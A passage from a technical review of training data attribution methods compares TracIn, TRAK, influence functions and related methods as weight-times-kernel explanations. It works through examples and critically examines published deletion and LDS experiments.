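The product is a generalized representer only if K_H is a true kernel, which requires every eigenvalue of H to be positive. This holds at a well-defined minimum, but deep networks seldom reach one, and Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, doubt that one can rely on optimality at all. Suppose H has an eigenvalue of −0.5 in some direction, and an example's gradient has length 1 and points that way. The example's similarity to itself is then −2, but the inner product of a vector with itself can't be negative.

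Damping adds a constant δ to every eigenvalue. This makes the matrix invertible when some eigenvalues are zero, and it gives a true kernel if δ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. A smaller δ can make the problem worse by moving a negative eigenvalue closer to zero, which makes its inverse larger in magnitude. The implementation that Tsai and colleagues used sets δ to 0.01, which would change an eigenvalue of −0.011 to −0.001 and the self-similarity in that direction from −91 to −1,000.

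A safer remedy is to replace H by a matrix that cannot have negative eigenvalues. By the chain rule,

H = (1/n) Σ_i L″_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ + (1/n) Σ_i L′_i ∇²f(x_i),

where L′_i and L″_i are derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. If the loss is convex in the output, negative eigenvalues can come only from the terms with ∇²f, the network's own curvature. The generalized Gauss–Newton approximation drops those terms. They matter least when the network fits its data well, since the L′_i are then small. Yang and colleagues instead use a Fisher matrix, which they build from products of the loss gradients. Either matrix may still have zero eigenvalues, but any positive δ fixes that.

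### TracIn

TracIn tracks the loss on a test example during training. Each time gradient descent uses a training example, the test loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two examples' loss gradients. Garima and colleagues add up these reductions over all the steps that used the training example. Replaying every step is impractical, so their TracInCP variant uses saved checkpoints and treats each training example as if it had been used once at each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that TracIn needs no matrix inversion, but that relying on selected checkpoints may make it less accurate.

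Tsai and colleagues replace the test loss with the prediction, which turns the score into

φ(i→x) = Σ_t α_i^t K_t(x_i, x).

Here α_i^t is the learning rate times the target derivative at checkpoint t, and K_t is the NTK at that checkpoint. In general, the sum over checkpoints does not factor into a single weight and a single kernel. If the NTK never changed, it would factor out and leave a single total weight, much like a tracking weight. If the weights kept the same proportions at every checkpoint, they would factor out and leave a sum of kernels, which is also a kernel.

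Take three training examples and two checkpoints, with weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) and the kernel tables

K₁ = [[1, 0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1, 0], [0.5, 0, 1]] and K₂ = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0.5], [0, 0.5, 1]].

Multiplying each row by its weight and adding the two tables gives these scores:

| Effect of | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

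The product around the cycle 1→2→3→1 is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and in the other direction it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This violates the symmetric cycle axiom, which any explanation of the form weight times kernel satisfies. Examples 1 and 2 affect each other equally, as do 1 and 3, so all three weights would have to be equal. Examples 2 and 3 would then also affect each other equally, but 2 affects 3 twice as much as 3 affects 2. Tsai and colleagues call TracIn an extension of their framework to several kernels.

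The choice of checkpoint can change which training examples rank as most influential. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images and ranked the training set by each image's influence on itself. More mislabelled deer and frogs appeared near the top when they used the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks when they used the 150th.

The original TracInCP, which scores the test loss, has the product form if the kernel is defined on input-label pairs. It is a sum, with positive coefficients, of inner products of loss gradients, so it is itself a kernel, and every training example has weight 1.

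### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, linearize a trained classifier around its final parameters and treat it as a logistic regression on gradients. To keep this affordable, they multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to k entries while roughly preserving inner products. Write ψ_i for the shortened gradient of training example i, ψ(x) for that of the test example, and Ψ for the table with the ψ_i as rows. The core score is

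φ(i→x) = (1 − p_i) ψ(x)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ψ_i,

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The factor 1 − p_i is the negative loss derivative when the output is the log-odds of the correct class. The rest is a kernel, because ΨᵀΨ has no negative eigenvalues. Since this output depends on the label, the kernel compares input–label pairs, and the test example needs a label too.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse a fuller score that divides by 1 − h_i, where

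h_i = L″_i ψ_iᵀ(ΨᵀRΨ)⁻¹ψ_i

and R is the diagonal matrix of the L″_i. (The fuller score also has R inside the kernel's inverse.) This leave-one-out correction involves only the training example, so it becomes part of the weight. For A and B, the corresponding h is 0.625 for both points. Dividing the influence estimates of 0.25 and −0.05 by 0.375 gives 0.67 and −0.13, exactly the effects of deletion. Park and colleagues dropped the correction because it made little difference in their experiments. The h_i average k/n, so the correction is usually small when there are many more examples than projected dimensions.

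TRAK then combines several models trained on random subsets of the data. Park and colleagues average the weights and the kernels separately before multiplying them, mainly for numerical stability. The result is still a weight times a kernel, because an average of kernels is a kernel. Averaging the finished scores would create the same problem as in TracIn. With the two checkpoints above, separate averaging gives weights (1, 1.5, 1) and a similarity of 0.25 between any two examples, and the cycle products agree.

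The last step, soft thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any score within that amount of zero to zero. It is used because only a few training examples are expected to matter for each prediction. With a threshold of 0.3, the effect of example 2 on example 1 shrinks from 0.375 to 0.075, and the effect of example 1 on example 2 drops from 0.25 to 0. Both self-scores stay positive, so no symmetric kernel can produce this result.

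### Methods outside the class

The datamodels method, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, trains many models on random subsets of the training data. For each test point, it fits a sparse linear regression that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in that model's subset. The regression coefficients are the examples' scores. Each regression is fitted separately, with no constraint linking the coefficients for different test points.

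Integrated Influence keeps the training inputs fixed, gradually moves their labels from a baseline to the true values, and sums the influence along the way. With squared loss and a single step, an example's weight is its label minus its baseline label. Ordinary influence functions correspond to using the model's own predictions as the baseline, so perfectly fitted examples get zero weight. Yang and colleagues instead partly untrain the model on the test example and use its predictions as the baseline. Fitted examples can then get nonzero weight, but the weights depend on the test point, so this method is not a generalized representer.

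| Method | Weight | Kernel | Generalized representer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Surrogate derivative | Last layer | Yes |
| Influence functions | Target derivative | Inverse Hessian | Yes, if all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive |
| Tracking representer with NTK | Tracking weight | NTK at one set of parameters | Yes |
| TracInCP on predictions | Target derivative at each checkpoint | NTK at each checkpoint | Not in general |
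| TracInCP on losses | 1 | Sum of loss-gradient inner products | Yes, on input–label pairs |
| TRAK before thresholding | 1 − p_i, averaged over models | Projected gradients, averaged over models | Yes, on input–label pairs |
| TRAK after thresholding | No single weight | No single kernel | Not in general |
| Data Shapley | None: average effect on performance across subsets | None | No |
| Datamodels | None: separate regression for each test point | None | Not in general |
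| Integrated Influence | Depends on the test point | Inverse Hessian at each step | Not in general |

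## What do the experiments and later studies show?

The axioms allow many combinations of weight and kernel, so choosing between them requires experiments. Tsai and colleagues compared several combinations by deleting training examples and retraining. Tracking weights had the highest average score in every comparison of weights, while the best kernel varied between datasets. Later studies examine the weights and kernels more closely but do not repeat these tests.

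### The deletion test

All four tasks have two classes with 5,000 to 6,000 training examples each. The image classifiers separate 1s from 5s (MNIST) and airplanes from automobiles (CIFAR-10). The text classifiers separate toxic from harmless comments (Toxicity) and world news from sports (AG News). All are three-layer convolutional networks. The image networks have about 95,000 parameters and the text networks 1.6 million, of which over 90 percent are word embeddings. Test accuracy is between 92 and 98 percent, except on Toxicity, where it is 80 percent.

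For each test point, a method ranks the training examples by how much they harm the prediction, starting with the most negative score. Tsai and colleagues delete the top 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent, retrain each time, and record how much the prediction score rises. AUC-DEL− is the average rise, including a zero for deleting nothing, and higher is better. Many of the averages exceed 1, so they cannot be changes in probability. If the output is the log-odds of a class, a rise of 3.5 multiplies the odds by about 33.

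The results are averages over 10 test points for each of 50 image networks or 200 text networks.

### Comparing the weights

The first experiment used the NTK at the end of training and varied only the weights. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate derivative | 1.88 ± 0.25 | 2.27 ± 0.18 | – | – |
| Target derivative | 2.41 ± 0.30 | 2.81 ± 0.20 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.88 ± 0.27 |
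| Tracking | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |
| None (random deletion) | −0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.26 |

The intervals for tracking and the target derivative do not overlap on any dataset. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss is nearly flat by the end of training, so its derivatives at that point carry less information than the sum over all training steps.

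The test may also favour tracking. Deleting 10 percent removes about 1,200 examples at once, and the effect of a group can be much larger than the effects of its members. With the two identical training examples discussed earlier, deleting one copy lowers the prediction by 0.13, but deleting both lowers it by 0.8. For well-fitted examples, target derivatives are close to zero, which is consistent with the small effect of deleting one copy, while tracking weights stay large, which is consistent with the large effect of deleting the whole group.

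Tsai and colleagues report the surrogate derivative for only one penalty, λ = 0.02, so a different penalty might narrow the gap.

### Comparing the kernels

The second experiment kept the tracking weights and varied the kernel.

| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3.44 ± 0.46 | 2.26 ± 0.13 | 1.34 ± 0.22 | 2.14 ± 0.27 |
| NTK, start | 3.18 ± 0.46 | 1.35 ± 0.20 | 0.63 ± 0.22 | 1.81 ± 0.27 |
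| NTK, middle | 3.63 ± 0.49 | 2.67 ± 0.19 | 1.90 ± 0.23 | 2.54 ± 0.28 |
| NTK, end | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |
| Inverse Hessian | 3.66 ± 0.49 | 3.46 ± 0.19 | 0.42 ± 0.20 (last layer only) | 0.92 ± 0.26 (last layer only) |

On MNIST the choice of kernel hardly matters. On CIFAR-10 the NTK from the end of training scores more than twice as high as the NTK from the start. If the NTK stayed fixed during training, as it does in the infinite-width limit, the three NTK rows would have the same scores. The gap shows that these networks learned features the initial kernel lacks.

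The inverse-Hessian kernel does well on images but badly on text, where Tsai and colleagues computed it for the last layer only. They attribute the poor text results to this restriction, but it cannot explain the whole drop. The plain last-layer kernel uses the same layer and weights, yet scores 1.34 and 2.14 on the text datasets, compared with 0.42 and 0.92 for the inverse-Hessian kernel. Some of the drop must come from the inverse Hessian itself, or from the random sampling and damping used to compute it.

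### Comparison with existing methods

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 4.20 ± 0.52 | 2.84 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.23 | 2.18 ± 0.27 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 ± 0.32 | 3.02 ± 0.21 | 0.26 ± 0.20 | 0.75 ± 0.26 |
| Representer points | 2.51 ± 0.30 | 1.65 ± 0.19 | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 0.86 ± 0.25 |
| Tracking, NTK | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |
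| Tracking, inverse Hessian | 3.66 ± 0.49 | 3.46 ± 0.19 | 0.42 ± 0.20 | 0.92 ± 0.26 |

Tracking with the NTK beats TracIn on CIFAR-10 and Toxicity. It has a higher average on AG News and a lower one on MNIST, but the intervals overlap in both cases. TracIn used seven checkpoints, one of them the untrained network, while the tracking weights include every training step.

Only the MNIST results support Tsai and colleagues' conclusion that tracking with the inverse Hessian is comparable to TracIn and that both outperform the other methods. TracIn ranks fourth of five on CIFAR-10, and the inverse-Hessian version is far behind TracIn on text.

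The weights have a more consistent effect. Influence functions use the same kernel as the last row, and representer points use the same kernel as the last-layer tracking results in the previous table. Replacing their weights with tracking weights raises the average on all four datasets, as it did for the NTK, though the gains for the inverse Hessian kernel on the two text datasets are within the margin of error.

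All of these results are for small networks and one kind of deletion. Tsai and colleagues also retrained after deleting the most helpful examples, but they report no results. They did not include TRAK or datamodels in the comparison. TracIn is the only method they compared that is not a generalized representer, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the product form reduces accuracy. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because Tsai and colleagues appear to have treated ten test points from the same network as independent.

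### Fitted examples and noisy scores

Influence functions give a perfectly fitted example no influence, and Yang and colleagues designed Integrated Influence to avoid this. They tested it with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a standard measure of accuracy. To compute it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output at a test point by adding up the influence scores of the examples it was trained on. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Yang and colleagues used the test loss as the output.

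They trained 5,000 networks on subsets of 5,000 MNIST images. Influence functions scored 0.10, TRAK 0.11, TracIn 0.14 and Integrated Influence 0.16. This order fits their explanation, because influence functions and TRAK give fitted examples almost no weight, while TracIn counts what those examples contributed earlier in training. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no error margins.

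The linear regression results fit the explanation less well. With nearly noise-free training labels, which the model can fit closely, influence functions did about as well as Integrated Influence (0.856 against 0.859). The large gap (0.423 against 0.768) appeared when the training labels were noisy and the test labels were clean. A likelier cause of the gap is that these scores predict the squared test error. When that error is small compared with the changes from retraining, the loss no longer changes in proportion to the prediction. Generalized representers avoid this problem because they explain the prediction itself.

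An LDS as low as 0.16 does not by itself mean that the scores are poor. Two networks trained on the same subset can give different outputs because of random initialization and data order, and no attribution method can predict that difference. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this noise lowers the correlation. If λ is now the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, and each subset's output is an average over R networks, then

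measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

They estimate a typical λ of 3.43 for ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. At that value, even perfect scores would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one network per subset and about 0.77 with five. For two language tasks, λ was only 0.19 and 0.39. Yang and colleagues trained one network per subset, so noise probably lowered all their correlations. This should not change the ranking of the methods much, because noise lowers every method's correlation at a given test point by the same factor. AUC-DEL− is an average, not a correlation, so training noise widens its intervals but does not pull it towards zero.

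Using few subsets also lowers the LDS. On average, the rank correlation from M subsets differs from the true value ρ by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. With ρ = 0.48 and τ = 0.33, four subsets would give 0.39 on average and 32 would give 0.47. After correcting for this bias, Vary and colleagues estimated TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 as accurately with 32 subsets as the usual method does with 96. Their separate noise correction reduced the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five.

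### Attribution along the training path

Tracking weights do not account for how later steps would change if an example's contribution were missing. In the earlier kernel model for A and B, the first step gives A a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.4 to the prediction at the test point. If we leave A out of that step, the error at A is larger in the second step, so that step restores half of the missing weight, and B's weight ends up less negative. After two steps, the prediction is only 0.15 lower, but the tracking weight still includes the full 0.4 contribution.

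Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study methods that include this response. Their reference is the change in validation loss after leaving an example out of one step and rerunning the rest of training. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an existing method estimates this change as

η_s ∇L(θ_T, z)ᵀ [Π_t (I − η_t H_t)] ∇L(θ_s, z_i),

where z_i is the training example, s is the step that leaves it out, z is the validation example and θ_T are the final parameters. The product runs over the later steps t. Each factor describes how one of them shrinks or redirects the initial disturbance, with H_t the Hessian for that step's batch.

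Most modern models are trained with AdamW rather than SGD. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so removing a training example also changes the size and direction of later updates. Deng and colleagues derive a version of the estimate that accounts for these averages. The table gives the rank correlation of the original and AdamW versions with the reference for some of their AdamW-trained models.

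| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD version | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The first row is the closest to the text experiments of Tsai and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 but computed tracking weights as if the optimizer were SGD. At that learning rate, the SGD version is almost unrelated to the reference. Yet tracking weights did find harmful text examples, with an AUC-DEL− of 2.08 on Toxicity against 0.15 for random deletion. That deletion test removes hundreds of examples from all of training, while the test in the first row leaves a single example out of a single step. Treating Adam as SGD may therefore make tracking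 scores less accurate but not useless.

Even the AdamW version becomes less accurate with higher learning rates and with more steps between the omission and the end of training, because it treats each step's response as linear and the errors accumulate. These errors matter when choosing training data. In four settings, Deng and colleagues found that picking examples by their effect a few steps ahead worked at least as well as picking them by their effect over the whole training run.

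### Errors in TRAK's kernel

Tong and colleagues examined the approximations TRAK uses to reduce computation. Their theory covers models with fewer parameters than training examples. They compare two extremes, an example's effect on itself and its effect on an unrelated test point. Self-effects are larger by a factor of about ‖β*‖, the length of the true parameter vector. Linearizing the network causes errors as large as the effects themselves, so it can change the exact ranking of examples. But self-effects stay much larger than effects on unrelated points, so a user can still tell strong influences from weak ones.

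Random projection can destroy the separation between self-effects and unrelated effects. Shortening the gradients from d entries to k multiplies self-effects by about k/d and unrelated effects by about √(k/d), so self-effects shrink more. The first factor is about k/d because the self-similarities of all the training examples add up to k under TRAK's kernel.

In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of self-effects by the 95th percentile of unrelated effects. A ratio below 1 means that the two groups overlap. The true ratio was 1.66, and linearization lowered it to 1.49. It was 1.42 after projection to 150 entries, 0.89 with 50 entries, and 0.42 with 20.

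Users of TRAK often compress gradients much further. Vary and colleagues reduced GPT-2's gradients from 124 million entries, one per parameter, to 2,048, a ratio of about 60,000 to 1. The theory does not cover this case because GPT-2 has far more parameters than there were training examples. The shrinkage also depends on the inverse matrix in TRAK's kernel. A plain NTK has no such matrix, and suitably scaled random projection preserves its inner products on average, so tracking representers with that kernel would not lose self-effects in the same way.

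### Agreement between kernels

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on five language tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Four methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use embeddings from other models, and three use word overlap. Eleven of the twelve score a training document by the inner product of its features and the test document's. These eleven are generalized representers that give every example a weight of 1 and differ only in the kernel.

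Scores agreed moderately between methods that use the same kind of information. Agreement between methods that use different kinds was low and varied by task, but it was stable across models. The product form therefore leaves much of the ranking undetermined.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods perform similarly in practice because they agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ. They test this by drawing random pairs of documents and using the difference between one method's scores to predict which document the other method ranks higher. But Kendall's τ, one of their measures for full rankings, also counts how many pairs two methods put in the same order. A τ of 0.3 means that the methods agree on 65 percent of pairs, so the prediction test adds little new information.

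### Uptake

Yang and colleagues list generalized representers among gradient-based methods but do not test them. Tong and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Vary and colleagues do not cite the 2023 paper. These are too few papers to measure its influence.

The newer methods still give each training example a separate score, but some, such as Integrated Influence, do not compute it as a weight times a kernel value. Methods that estimate influence along the training path compare a training example's gradient at one step with a test example's gradient at the end of training, so their scores generally do not come from a symmetric kernel.

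The LDS also assumes that each example has a single score, since it adds up the scores in each subset. With two identical training examples, each copy needs a score of 0.13 to predict the effect of removing one copy, but 0.4 to predict the effect of removing both.
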